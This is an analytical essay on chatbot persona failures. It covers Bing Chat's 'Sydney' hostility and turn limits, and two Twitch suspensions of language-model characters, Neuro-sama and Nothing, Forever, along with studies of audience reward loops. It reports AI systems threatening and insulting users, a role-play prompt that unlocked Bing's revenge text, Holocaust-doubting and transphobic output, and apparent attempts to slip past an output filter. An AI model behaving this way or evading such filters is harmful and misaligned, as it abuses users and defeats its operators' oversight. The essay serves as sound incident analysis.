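From 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session and 50 turns per user per day, with each turn consisting of one question and one reply. Microsoft said the context had to be cleared at the end of every session "so the model won't get confused".

A five-turn limit would have stopped Roose ten messages before he mentioned the shadow self, and would have ended the argument about the year before Bing began scolding the user. It would not have prevented Bing's threat to von Hagen. The user who asked about lost memories would still have seen Bing lament being Bing Search, on the last permitted turn.

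So even if the limits worked, their success is weak evidence about the cause. They kept the model from reading pages of its own repetitions, but they also left users too little time to set up a role-play or wear down a refusal. If hostility needs a build-up, short sessions should be calmer whether the build-up comes from the model or the user.

Willison noted that, from the date the limits took effect, the chatbot also answered questions about itself with "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reports the same response to questions about its feelings or about Sydney. Refusing such questions would have disrupted all three conversations about the chatbot's own nature, including the short ones. If hostile transcripts became rarer after 17 February, outsiders could not tell whether the shorter sessions or the forbidden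 topics caused the change.

Many testers wanted long conversations back, and Microsoft relaxed the limits in steps. In its 21 February post, *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft raised them to six turns a session and 60 a day and described the original trouble as "a handful of cases". The daily limit rose to 100 on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (Huculak, 2023) records three more increases in March, the last to 20 turns a session. By 1 June, users had 30 turns a session and 300 a day (Windows Central, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

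Sessions of 20 turns are longer than the 15 questions Microsoft had first named as the danger point. The company evidently thought they had become safe enough, which suggests that it was relying on other changes by then. In its April document, Microsoft said it was changing the product daily. It still listed the turn limit as a remedy for what it now called "conversational drift", and said it was evaluating additional approaches. A clean test would have varied only the length of the conversation. Microsoft may have run one internally, but it did not publish the results.

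### Complaints from India in 2022

Microsoft said in a post on 21 February that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. But users outside the company had complained of very similar behaviour three months earlier.

On 23 November 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. She wrote that it had become rude after she compared it with a robot named Sofia. When she warned that she might report it, it replied that nobody would listen to her and told her, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Willison, in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another reply from the thread, in which the chatbot refuses all feedback and says "I am perfect and superior". A second user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with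 Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that the customer service representative who answered did not seem to understand the complaint.

Mollman could not independently confirm that the quoted replies were real, but their date is good evidence that they were. The thread was on Microsoft's own site, and in November 2022 there were no famous Sydney transcripts for a hoaxer to copy. The replies also share several features with those of February, such as strings of short sentences and pairs of insulting alternatives for the user ("either foolish or hopeless"). Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature that it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

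It is less clear how much the company knew. According to Matsakis, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, tweeted that Sydney had drawn no complaints of this kind during a year of use in several markets, but later acknowledged that his team seemed to have overlooked some. Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) reports instead that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive responses dating back to November. In that article, the company said only that it continued to tune its techniques, which doesn't show that anyone had acted on Gupta's complaint.

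Microsoft may have missed the hostility because of what it was measuring. Its April document describes testers who tried to break the system, and software that simulated users in conversations. The measures it lists cover harmful content, unsupported claims and attempts to bypass the rules. A chatbot could do well on all of these and still sulk or tell a user she is doomed. Microsoft could still have seen this misbehaviour before release by reading its own forum.

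### Weak training, role-play and search results

The complaints from India help test the explanations that outsiders proposed. One was that Microsoft had not trained the model enough. OpenAI's ChatGPT had been public since the end of November and had produced a much narrower range of strange transcripts. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies and further training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Willison suspected that Microsoft had relied on the system prompt instead.

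In a long LessWrong forum discussion titled *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, one commenter proposed that Bing Chat was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without the training stage that uses human ratings. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was GPT-4. The commenter regarded the missing stage as confirmed too, but the arguments for it in the thread are largely indirect. One is that a launch presentation about the chatbot's training did not seem to mention such a stage. Another is a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to train the model more to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses".

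Weak training is the best available explanation of why Bing Chat behaved so differently from ChatGPT, but an unfinished GPT-4 may not fully account for the difference. Parakhin wrote that the first version of Sydney used another model, Turing-Megatron, which Microsoft replaced through gradual iterations. It is not public which model insulted Gupta. If it was an older one, the fault must lie partly in something Microsoft carried over from one model to the next, such as instructions or training dialogues. The same commenter suspected the dialogues, because Microsoft had spent years building chatbots for casual conversation.

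Another explanation is that users cued a role and the model played it. Some of the best evidence comes from Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery. He had copied other people's prompts but could not reproduce the behaviour they reported. He then asked the chatbot about von Hagen. It had information about the leaked rules but called him "friendly and intelligent" and said it would not seek revenge. It wrote several paragraphs about revenge only after Thompson told it to pretend to be Sydney, free of its rules. A filter deleted the paragraphs before he could take a screenshot. In a later session he had it invent an opposite of itself, which it named Venom, and describe what Venom would do to Kevin Liu.

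Role-play explains much of what Thompson and Roose drew out, whatever it implies about the danger of such a system. It doesn't explain the argument about the year well, since that user wanted cinema times. A participant in the LessWrong discussion reported that the chatbot became suspicious at an innocent question about pictures made from text characters. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) cites a conversation in which the chatbot claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" on learning that the user was a journalist. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that users were provoking the chatbot rather than programming it, because the same remarks would not have drawn such hostility from ChatGPT. That seems right for these cases. The users' messages triggered the defensiveness, but the tendency to react that way came from the model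 or its instructions.

Search was a third route. People's tweets and articles about Sydney entered Bing's index, and a question about the chatbot could bring them into its context. This text described the model as a volatile character called Sydney and named people who had exposed its secrets. The chatbot's threat to von Hagen is the clearest example, since the reply mentions his tweet. When a reporter from Tom's Hardware asked who had harmed it, the chatbot named von Hagen and Liu. It also disputed news coverage of itself. The Jakarta Post's *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* (2023), a report from the agency AFP, quotes it as calling a news story part of a "smear campaign against me and Microsoft". When someone gave it a link to Willison's article, it replied that he had made the whole thing up for entertainment.

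Search results can't have created the Sydney character. Gupta's complaint came before there was any coverage to retrieve, and the argument about the year had nothing to do with Sydney's reputation. Retrieval didn't reliably produce hostility either. When Thompson asked neutral questions, the chatbot retrieved the same tweets and answered mildly. He found that a search usually returned the chatbot to its ordinary manner, as it did when Roose asked about rakes. Thompson guessed that the most recent answer had the most influence on the next one, so a page of bland facts restored the bland persona. Coverage of Sydney probably gave the chatbot specific targets when the question already invited resentment.

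### Sydney in the training data of later models

In 2023, the commenter who had proposed the weak-training theory also predicted that the published transcripts would teach future models the Sydney persona. Training data can affect every conversation a later model has, whereas a search result affects only one. The web now held thousands of descriptions of an AI that resented its makers and threatened its users. Even if Microsoft removed the name from its own data, other developers could still train on those articles.

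About a year and a half later, a commenter in the same discussion cited reports that the prediction was coming true. People had described Sydney-like personas in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft Copilot that brought up their own training unprompted or wrote manipulative and threatening things. The commenter called both "possibly downstream" of the Bing transcripts because the timing fitted.

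A model trained on the transcripts can learn who Sydney was and imitate it when asked, just as it can imitate a character from a novel. Timing alone is not enough evidence that the transcripts also make a model behave like Sydney when nobody asks. Science fiction was full of resentful machines long before 2023, and Bing Chat itself behaved this way without any Sydney transcripts to learn from. Copilot is an especially poor test because it is Bing Chat under a new name and may have inherited the behaviour by routes other than web articles. A developer could test the transcripts' effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with the Sydney material and one without, and counting how often each turns hostile in ordinary conversations. The reports in the discussion can't be used to estimate that rate, because they are individual conversations that people found striking enough to share.

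## Two Twitch suspensions in early 2023: Neuro-sama and Nothing, Forever

On 6 February 2023, the streaming site Twitch suspended *Nothing, Forever*, a cartoon sitcom with dialogue generated by a language model, after its lead character made hostile remarks about transgender people in a stand-up routine. Less than four weeks earlier, Twitch had suspended the channel of Neuro-sama, an AI streamer that had cast doubt on the Holocaust.

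Twitch streamers broadcast live video, and viewers comment in a chat beside it. Neuro-sama spent much of its time on air answering that chat, while the characters in the sitcom Nothing, Forever talked to one another. Tay's fame had led many people to think that audiences make such characters abusive, and the two suspensions are a rough test of that idea.

### Neuro-sama's design

Vedal, a pseudonymous programmer, created the first Neuro-sama in 2018 to play osu!, a game in which players click shapes to the beat of a song. That version could not talk. On 19 December 2022 he relaunched it as a VTuber, a streamer who appears as an animated character, usually controlled by a human performer. According to Vice's *This Virtual Twitch Streamer is Controlled Entirely By AI*, he combined a large language model with an anime-style voice and a free sample avatar. The model took viewers' chat messages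 as input, and Neuro-sama spoke its replies aloud while playing osu! or Minecraft.

Neuro-sama didn't answer every message. Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023) quotes Vedal as saying that it "picks what to respond to within a limited window", but he did not explain how it picked. The method matters when people are trying to bait a character, because a system that favoured unusual messages would answer more of the baiting.

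Vedal would not go into detail about the model either. He confirmed only that it was a large language model trained on text from the internet, and in February he told Kotaku that Neuro-sama used "a combination of state of the art AI models and algorithms". Without the model's name, its training data or its system prompt, outsiders can't tell how much of Neuro-sama's manner Vedal wrote and how much came from the model.

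Before the suspension, Vedal told Vice that he had many filters, some of them AI systems, but still needed a human moderator. He also said that he usually improved the AI before going live each day. Neuro-sama could therefore change from one day to the next, which makes it hard to match a remark to a particular version.

### The Holocaust remark

Neuro-sama made its most notorious remark on 28 December, nine days after the relaunch. Kotaku reports that someone in the chat asked about the Holocaust and it replied, "I'm not sure if I believe it." Morrissy's *AI VTuber Neuro-sama Banned From Twitch After Holocaust Denial Comment* gives the date and the same wording. A clip drew more than half a million views on Twitter, according to Mein-MMO's *Viewers extract terrible statements from AI streamer on Twitch*. The channel's live audience averaged 2,383 in its first month, so nearly everyone who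 saw the remark saw it in a clip, without the rest of the stream.

Press reports differ on what led up to the remark and partly on its wording. Mein-MMO reports that a viewer asked whether the Holocaust really happened, and that Neuro-sama first asked the chat whether anyone had heard of it. The website Stealth Optional also includes Neuro-sama's question but follows it with "I don't think it happened", which is a denial rather than an expression of doubt. The quotes could be parts of one longer answer. Mein-MMO's English text is a machine translation from German, so small differences in its wording mean little, but translation doesn't explain Stealth Optional's version.

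In *Cutesy AI Live Streamer Goes Off the Rails, Denies Holocaust*, Al-Sibai calls the denial "spontaneous", but Al-Sibai relies on Kotaku's report and may have meant only that no viewer supplied the words. A question from the chat most likely prompted the denial, which would make this provoked misbehaviour, though the provocation was mild. Mein-MMO describes viewers who enjoyed asking controversial questions to see what would happen, but a curious child could also ask whether the Holocaust happened.

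Some of Neuro-sama's other offensive replies also followed questions. When a viewer asked about women's rights, it said no such rights existed. When another asked about the trolley problem, a puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several, it proposed throwing a fat person onto the tracks because "he deserves it". A standard version of the puzzle involves pushing a fat man in front of the trolley, but Neuro-sama added the reason.

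Vedal said Neuro-sama tried to make "witty and comical remarks about whatever is said in chat". If he was right, the fault lay in the intended persona, not in drift away from it. A model set up to joke about anything viewers mention will sometimes joke about genocide, and plenty of the internet text it learned from treats shock as wit. His explanation fits the trolley reply better than the Holocaust one, since "I'm not sure if I believe it" is hardly a joke. That reply could equally be a weak model's noncommittal answer to a question about belief.

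Kotaku also observed that Neuro-sama often went long stretches without saying anything hateful, even though some viewers were trying to make it do so. The clips therefore left out a much larger number of harmless replies, which nobody counted.

### Vedal's repairs and the two-week ban

Vedal told Kotaku in early January that he had been strengthening the filters since the first few streams, and that Neuro-sama would no longer talk about the Holocaust. He also said he curated its training data by hand to reduce bias, and that a team now moderated the chat and checked everything Neuro-sama said.

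Blocking a subject also stops good answers about it. Later versions of Neuro-sama say "filtered" in place of a blocked line. It is unclear whether the moderators in January could stop a line before the audience heard it. In February, Vedal said that, apart from singing, his only control over Neuro-sama's speech was "the ability to cancel anything that could potentially compromise Twitch's ToS" (terms of service).

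On 11 January 2023, Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks. Vedal wrote to fans on Discord that he was "not sure why something about hateful conduct", and that he would appeal. Kotaku (2023) could not tell which incident had led to the suspension, and Twitch did not immediately respond to its questions. Sportskeeda cautioned that Vedal's message, which circulated as a screenshot, was unconfirmed.

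Many people attributed the ban to the Holocaust remark of 28 December, and Morrissy points out that Twitch's rules prohibit denying a genocide. Stealth Optional reports that the ban came shortly after the remark, but two weeks had passed and Vedal had already changed the filters. Twitch may have been slow to act, or it may have been responding to a later remark that never became widely known. If it was punishing a later remark, the filter changes had failed; otherwise, the ban doesn't show whether they worked.

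Neuro-sama returned on 25 January. According to Mein-MMO's *What happened to the AI that attracted thousands of viewers*, Vedal had promised changes to prevent another ban. The channel had gained about 92,000 followers in the month before the suspension, and by early February it had nearly 140,000 in all. On 1 February, Neuro-sama spent a stream commenting on videos that Vedal had chosen from fans' suggestions. They included *Nothing, Forever*, which Twitch suspended five days later.

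### A sitcom that wrote itself

*Nothing, Forever* had been running around the clock since 14 December 2022. Skyler Hartle and Brian Habersberger, of the group Mismatch Media, created it to parody the American sitcom *Seinfeld*. Four blocky characters stood around a New York apartment and talked. In some scenes the lead, Larry Feinberg, performed stand-up comedy for an imaginary audience. Vice's *‘Nothing, Forever’ Is An Endless ‘Seinfeld’ Episode Generated by AI* quotes one creator as saying that software generated everything except the artwork and the laugh track, including the camera cuts and music.

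OpenAI's language model GPT-3 generated the dialogue. In a later interview with 404 Media, *‘This…Is Horrible’*, Habersberger said the team defined the characters' personalities and some of their relationships, then left events in their lives mostly to the system.

Late on Sunday 5 February, Larry complained that about 50 people were in the club and nobody was laughing. He asked for suggestions, got none, and said he was thinking of "a bit about how being transgender is actually a mental illness". He also considered bits about all liberals being secretly gay and about transgender people ruining society. Then he said again that nobody was laughing and ended the set.

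Vice's *AI-Generated ‘Seinfeld’ Show Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* prints the routine and a team member's message blaming it for the 14-day suspension. PC Gamer's *That AI generated Seinfeld show has already been suspended from Twitch* notes that Twitch had not confirmed the cause. But the ban came soon after the routine, so the cause is much less doubtful than in Neuro-sama's case.

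The routine resembles a familiar scene in which a failing comedian tries something offensive to get a reaction. Once the model had written that nobody was laughing, an offensive line may have become a likely continuation, without any viewer having to ask for one.

### A change of model and a missing check

Mismatch gave two accounts of the failure. In the first, the show's usual model, a version of GPT-3 called Davinci, began to fail that evening, and viewers saw a series of empty rooms. The team switched to Curie, a less sophisticated version, to keep the show running, and Curie produced the offensive text. The team said that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but "were not successful with Curie".

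Mismatch corrected that last point in a second account, a later post quoted in Peters's *The AI-powered Seinfeld spoof is set to return to Twitch*. It said it had "mistakenly believed" that it was using OpenAI's moderation system. The show had never sent the routine to the moderation tools, so the tools had not missed it. Kotaku's *Twitch's Popular AI-Powered Seinfeld Show Gets Banned For Transphobia* (2023) prints both accounts without noting that they conflict. The Guardian's *AI-generated Seinfeld parody banned on Twitch over transphobic standup bit* (2023) words the correction as if the Davinci model had failed to use the tools.

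A sign of the misunderstanding appeared about a week before the ban, when Vice, after interviewing Hartle, reported that the show had very little human moderation "outside of GPT-3's built-in moderation filters". In fact, OpenAI's moderation was a service that developers had to connect to their own software. The missing check had no visible effect while the dialogue stayed harmless.

How much the switch from Davinci to Curie contributed to the scandal depends on when the content check was missing. Mismatch's correction suggests that it was missing all along. If so, Davinci wrote nearly eight weeks of unfiltered dialogue without a known scandal, while Curie caused one within hours. However, 404 Media describes a "fallback system" without content moderation, which could mean that only Curie's output went unchecked. In that case, a filter might have been removing similar lines from Davinci's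 scripts for weeks, and Curie was not necessarily worse.

The show had been on air for about 1,270 hours. If the check was missing throughout, Curie ran for four hours (a guess), and an offensive routine was equally likely at any time, the chance of it falling in Curie's four hours would be about 0.3%. That figure makes the evidence against Curie look too strong, because the show drew large crowds only from the end of January and nobody may have noticed an earlier lapse. Counting only the last six days or so raises the chance to about 3%. The timing still suggests that Curie was responsible, though less strongly than eight quiet weeks would imply.

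Larry kept his name, face and manner of performing when the model changed, but the new model may have responded differently to the same instructions, as with Pim the quiz host. The developers made the switch in an emergency, to avoid interrupting the show. Developers have good reason to test a fallback model as thoroughly as the main one, since it will voice the same character, probably while they are busy fixing something else.

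Mismatch said it would not use Curie as a fallback again. It connected OpenAI's moderation service and tested whether harmful text still got through. It also planned a second check, in which a language model would answer questions about each piece of dialogue. Hartle told Peters that the tests looked good so far but that generative media had "an inherent uncertainty".

The show returned in March with a new cast. Its new lead, Leo Borges, opened episodes by writing a blog instead of performing stand-up. Habersberger told 404 Media that he could not say why the team had changed the characters. The changes removed the setting in which the failure had occurred, so a clean record afterwards would not show that the new filters worked. The changes also lost the show some goodwill, with one fan calling the new version "completely soulless and lifeless".

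### How far the two cases can be compared

The two suspensions resemble a natural experiment. Both shows launched on Twitch within the same week, used language models for comedy, and received two-week bans, but they differed in the role of live chat. Larry's routine in Nothing, Forever apparently had no hostile user behind it, so a character can produce hateful lines without being provoked by its audience. One case is enough to establish that, but it can't show whether Neuro-sama would have doubted the Holocaust if nobody had asked.

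It is not certain that the sitcom ran without input from viewers. Hartle told Vice in January that "the narrative actually evolves based on the audience". After the ban, he told Peters that Mismatch had built a system for audience interaction but decided not to launch it with the show. The later statement is more specific, and in January he had also described involving viewers as something the team was still thinking about. None of the accounts of the ban mentions a viewer steering Larry towards the routine.

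Neuro-sama had been on air for about 50 hours before its first famous failure, counting to the end of 28 December and assuming it streamed that month for the five hours a day that Vice later reported. The sitcom lasted roughly 25 times as long, although it probably had no working filter and Neuro-sama had several. Live chat may bring failures on sooner, but the difference could have other explanations. The sitcom had few viewers for most of that time, so earlier failures could have gone unnoticed. The models were also different, and Vedal's could have been more prone to such remarks than Davinci, with or without a chat.

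The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, has an entry for each show. *AI-Powered VTuber and Virtual Streamer Made Toxic Remarks on Twitch* cites a single news report from before the ban. *AI-Produced Livestream Sitcom Received Temporary Twitch Ban for Transphobic Segment* cites five. An automatic classifier labelled both incidents as toxic content, caused unintentionally by an AI after release. These labels don't distinguish a bad answer to a viewer's question from a routine that aired because nobody had connected the moderation service.

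Comedy may have contributed to these incidents as much as chat did. Vedal blamed Neuro-sama's attempts at wit, and Larry's offensive lines came in a stand-up set about a joke that wasn't getting laughs. A model that imitates edgy comedians can produce hostile material while staying in character, whether the cue comes from a viewer or from its own script. Neither the Holocaust remark nor Larry's routine contained a slur, so a filter that looked only for slurs would have let both through.

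## Neuro-sama since 2023: what its audience rewards

In January 2026, three years after its two-week ban, Neuro-sama's Twitch channel peaked at 343,215 subscribers, which made it the third most subscribed in the site's history. It has about a million followers there and another 1.1 million on the Chinese site Bilibili. In March 2023 Vedal introduced a second character, Evil Neuro, which has its own voice and a ruder, more melancholic manner. The character grew out of the idea of letting Neuro-sama talk to a clone of itself (Wei, He and Tyson, 2025, *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?*). Fans treat the pair as twin sisters. Vedal often joins the streams as a small green turtle, and in "developer streams" he debugs the software on air while viewers suggest changes.

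Neuro-sama has been in public for almost four years, compared with Tay's 16 hours, so if audiences make a character worse by rewarding its worst lines, the effect should have had time to appear. Four academic studies describe in some detail what Neuro-sama's viewers enjoy and pay for. None measured whether the character has become more offensive, so the studies are much better evidence about the rewards than about their effect on the character.

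### What viewers ask and what they pay for

Ye and colleagues surveyed 334 fans, interviewed 12 and analysed chat logs. They recruited mainly through fan groups and offered a Neuro-sama plush toy as a prize to three respondents. More than half of those who answered watched almost every day. The chat logs came from eight ordinary conversational streams, totalling about 21 hours. For comparison, the researchers collected slightly more footage from Filian and Camila, two human VTubers whose style is similarly playful.

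Neuro-sama's viewers sent 550,628 messages in those 21 hours, more than seven a second. The researchers removed meaningless fragments and had a language model sort the rest by purpose. Questions and commands addressed to the streamer were the largest group, at 26%, slightly ahead of general reactions such as "lol". In the human streamers' chats, general reactions dominated. A human coder who checked 100 messages from each channel mostly agreed with the model's labels.

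Viewers can also pay to have a message highlighted and read aloud. Neuro-sama received 838 of these, about 41 an hour, while Filian and Camila each received about 12 an hour. A second model used the minute of video around each message to classify it as an attempt to direct the stream or a reaction to something that had just happened. It classified 85% of Neuro-sama's paid messages as attempts to direct the stream, roughly one every 1¾ minutes, whereas more than half of those sent to the human streamers were reactions.

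The software can answer only a tiny share of the seven messages that arrive each second, so paying is a way to be heard. Ye and colleagues argue that money largely buys attention on a human's stream, but here it buys "procedural leverage over the model". This means a paying viewer is much more likely to get a sentence into the text the model uses to predict its next line.

However, steering does not have to involve provocation. In one of the paper's examples, a viewer paid to ask "What do you remember about me?" and Neuro-sama began asking viewers for their birthdays and "remembering" them. The 85% could consist mostly of friendly questions like this, because the coding scheme has no category for baiting. It does have a label for malicious chat messages, but that label would not cover a politely worded question about the Holocaust.

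About 42% of survey respondents had paid at some point. When asked to choose their one or two main reasons, 81% of them chose affection for Neuro-sama and 77% chose support for Vedal's work. If they kept to the limit of two, at most 42% of payers can have chosen any other reason, such as influencing the stream, testing the AI with a particular question or rewarding a funny moment. Most paying fans therefore don't say they are buying control, although most paid messages try to exercise it. The survey did not cover everyone who sent a message, so the fans who gave these reasons may not be the people who sent those messages.

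### What fans enjoy and what worries them

Wei and colleagues analysed far more text, about 108,000 Reddit posts and comments and 136,000 YouTube comments written between January 2023 and May 2025. A language model picked out the ones relevant to each research question, other software grouped them by topic, and the researchers read examples from each group. Behaviour that would normally count as a fault was discussed in 14.6% of the Reddit material and 11.7% of the YouTube comments. About a fifth of that discussion, or roughly 3% of the whole collection, concerned rudeness, swearing and insults.

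Fans mostly enjoyed these faults. They called a wrong sum, "10 + 9 = 21", Neuro-sama's mark of authenticity. They also found its insults funny, and one mocked anyone who took offence as "a fool getting triggered by AI". Wei and colleagues explain that fans don't take Neuro-sama's words seriously because there is no performer whose views they express. Viewers of human VTubers also forgive a good deal, but subjects such as racism remain off limits.

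Fans with that attitude excuse a cruel line for the same reason as a silly one, which makes their laughter a poor guide to harm. But the paper's examples are mainly swearing, teasing and threats against fellow performers, so they don't show that fans would laugh off racist abuse or another remark about the Holocaust.

The fans in another study sound more worried. *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026) analysed 1,891 comments from a fan-run YouTube channel that posts clips of the streams. The study took between two and 20 comments per video, divided equally between more and less popular ones. Of these comments, 14.22% concerned failures to regulate the character, 7.09% concerned biased or toxic behaviour that viewers blamed on its training data, and 9.25% concerned emotional harm. In total, about three in ten comments raised some risk.

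The 14.22% is a share of comments, not a failure rate. A single slip would raise it if fifty people discussed it, and a month of harmless streams would not lower it. The figure combines complaints about the difficulty of controlling the character live (5.97% of the sample) with complaints about the difficulty of teaching it better conduct (8.25%).

The difference in tone between the two studies may come partly from their methods. Hu and Freeman discarded comments of ten words or fewer, about two-thirds of those they had collected. This probably removed more jokes and cheers than worries, which usually take a sentence or two to explain. Even so, 18.51% of their sample praised Neuro-sama for pushing boundaries, including its apparent attempts to get round its filters, behaviour that other viewers feared.

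Some behaviour did put fans off. One commenter found it very uncomfortable to watch Evil Neuro repeatedly urge a guest streamer to mix chicken with drugs. But all these studies drew on fan communities, so they would be unlikely to include someone who heard one vile remark in 2023 and never came back.

### The feedback loop

Hu and Freeman describe the community as a "closed feedback loop", in which the people who help shape Neuro-sama's output also reward it, so its behaviour can become more extreme. The loop starts with a provocative line. Viewers laugh, some pay, and others clip the moment. The clip attracts people who want more of the same, and the character supplies it. One commenter thought the characters' sense of right and wrong depended on "what would be funny to twitch chat".

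There is good evidence that provocation gets laughs, at least from fans. The evidence that laughter leads viewers to pay is weaker. Rewarding a funny moment was a main reason for at most 42% of payers, and probably for far fewer.

The spread of Neuro-sama's income doesn't suggest that viewers pay for outrages either. Ye and colleagues measured how unevenly each streamer's paid-message income was spread across streams, from 0 if every stream earned the same to 1 if one stream earned everything. Neuro-sama scored 0.24, and the two humans scored 0.35 and 0.41. If viewers paid mainly for shocking remarks, Neuro-sama's income should rise sharply in the streams where it made them, unless it was about equally shocking in every stream. Eight streams are too few to settle this, and the researchers deliberately chose ordinary ones.

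The largest sums come at celebrations. On 23 December 2025, during a marathon stream for the anniversary of Neuro-sama's relaunch, viewers bought more than 110,000 subscriptions in one burst of giving. According to The Express Tribune (2025), attention then shifted to a question Neuro-sama had asked Vedal on air. The question, "Do you think I'll ever be real?", was sad and broke no rule.

In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 96% of fans had first found Neuro-sama through a video platform's recommendations, and eight of the 12 interviewees mainly watched clips. The people who choose clips therefore have a lot of influence over what newcomers expect, but a recommended video could as easily be a song as an insult. A view also doesn't mean approval, and TechRadar's *I’ve spent months tracking AI personalities like Twitch streamer Neuro-sama* cautions that interest in AI characters doesn't necessarily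 mean people want them.

Special events and Neuro-sama's talk about its own mind and existence were two of the most common reasons survey respondents gave for going from casual to regular viewers, at 19% each. During one such event, a birthday stream for Evil Neuro, many viewers thought Evil Neuro had received less than its sister, and some became loyal fans out of sympathy. The audience seems to reward pathos at least as much as cruelty. If the loop works at all, it might therefore produce a character that pleads more often rather than one that insults people more often. That would also be persona drift, and an output filter would be unlikely to catch it because asking to be loved is not barred content.

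The last link is the effect of audience approval on the character's behaviour. Part of this effect requires no change to the software. People who come for chaos ask chaotic questions, and a model that answers them will produce more chaos. A rise in offensive lines could therefore come entirely from the questions, without the model becoming more inclined to offend.

Vedal, who can change the character, also sees what viewers approve of. Viewers propose improvements during developer streams. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?* reports that when Neuro-sama began asking Vedal whether he loved it, viewers urged him to "say it back". Wei and colleagues found that popular fan inventions sometimes became official, as with Evil Neuro, which began as a variant of Neuro-sama and later became its twin sister. Influence through Vedal is the best-documented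 way the audience has permanently changed the characters, though he can refuse what viewers want. He earns his living from the channel, so he has reason both to keep it entertaining and to avoid another ban.

### Whether chat enters the training data

The loop would be more worrying if viewers' messages automatically became training data, because training on a night of baiting could affect every later stream. Neuro-sama answers chat, so the messages do enter its context, but a restart should undo that influence.

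Many viewers believe that the audience shapes Neuro-sama's behaviour. One told Vedal in a comment that he had "trained her on Reddit and Twitch chat", and another wrote that both chat and Vedal had trained her to be mean. Hu and Freeman adopt this belief in their analysis, writing that community input continuously shapes the character. But they studied comments, not the software, and they list as a limitation that they did not examine how viewers affect AI streamers.

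Jessa Lingel and Wanyan Wu studied 15 months of the streams and the official fan Discord. Lingel says that Neuro-sama's exchanges with chat "become part of her learning dataset". The Annenberg School for Communication, where Lingel teaches, quotes this without giving a source for the claim. Wu and Lingel's abstract, reproduced in Lane's *Papers*, describes their method as non-participant observation and textual analysis. Researchers using these methods can hear Vedal discuss his updates, but they can't see what he trains the model on. Lingel may be repeating something he said on air.

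Ye and colleagues say more cautiously that paid messages "may even influence future responses", depending on what data the platform keeps. Vedal came closest to addressing this in January 2023, when he said that he curated the training data by hand. If he still does, chat messages could affect the model's weights only after he had selected them. The audience would then not be training the character directly, though his selection could still favour funny and nasty exchanges.

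Fans also notice when Neuro-sama brings up jokes or events from earlier streams, and they value this as a sign that it is the same character. These callbacks show that some information survives a restart. It could be carried over by saved notes, fine-tuning or a line Vedal added to the system prompt. Wei and colleagues say only that past interactions are "presumably integrated" into the character's memory.

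Viewers could partly test whether chat has lasting effects on Neuro-sama by repeating an invented phrase throughout one stream and watching for it weeks later, in a conversation where nobody had mentioned it. Russell Thomas looked for the same kind of reuse in Tay's tweets. If the phrase came back, it would show a lasting effect, but not whether memory or training was responsible. Vedal could find out by clearing the stored memory and asking the old and new versions of the model the same questions.

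Since August 2026, Twitch chat can also reach AI training through Amazon, which owns Twitch. Gil (2026) reports in *Twitch Adds Setting Letting Users Opt Out of AI Training* that a channel's streams, clips and chat may help to train Amazon's generative models unless the user opts out. Unless Vedal has done so, his viewers' messages could end up in an Amazon model, but that doesn't mean Neuro-sama's model was trained on them.

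### How "filtered" became part of the show

When the output filter blocks one of Neuro-sama's lines, the voice says "filtered" in its place. Most chatbots with such a filter substitute a bland answer or a refusal. The two methods seem equally safe, because the audience never hears the blocked line, but their comic effect is very different.

Viewers learn from the announcement that a line was bad enough to block. They can imagine it, as they would with a bleep on television, and what they imagine may be ruder than the original. The announcement also comes where a punchline would. A viewer who asks a risky question gets a laugh if Neuro-sama answers it and a different kind of laugh if the filter blocks the answer.

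Viewers also enjoy the filter's failures, because the restriction gives a rebellious character something to rebel against. Wei and colleagues found that viewers hoped the filter would fail and celebrated when a swear word got through. "Neuro is just too powerful for the filter," one wrote. Vedal can also switch individual filters off, and fans have worked these settings into the characters' story. One commenter explained that the elder sister can't curse because she "was raised to a higher standard", while the younger is free to swear because she was left to her own devices.

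An audible block weakens security. Someone probing the system can infer from it that the model produced a barred answer and that only the filter stopped it, so they can keep the subject and change the wording. If the software substituted a dull remark, they might conclude that the model had not produced anything offensive and give up.

Because the voice says "filtered" aloud, anyone with the recordings can count how often it does so in an hour and see whether the number rises after an update, which a silent filter would not allow. The count would not show how many barred lines got through or how many harmless ones the filter stopped, but it would be one of the few measures of a public character's conduct that doesn't depend on which moments people chose to clip.

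Viewers tend to see intention in Neuro-sama's failures. Commenters in Hu and Freeman's sample admired it for garbling its speech to get itself unmuted, and suspected that it had misspelled a word on purpose so that a guest could not read the subtitles. The study doesn't establish that the model intended either. A model that produces thousands of lines will sometimes produce a misspelling that a filter doesn't recognise, and people will remember the ones that got through.

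A deliberate workaround is possible. If the word "filtered" stays in the context after a block, the model can continue the scene by rewording the line, as a character in a story would. Distinguishing this from luck would require the unfiltered text. If Neuro-sama misspells forbidden words far more often after a block than at other times, the viewers may be right that the workaround is deliberate.

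### Consistency and surprise

Fans want the character to surprise them and to stay consistent. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 90% rated the streams' unpredictability as an important part of the initial attraction, and 83% saw a coherent and distinctive personality in Neuro-sama's behaviour. One interviewee praised it as a role-play that "never breaks character".

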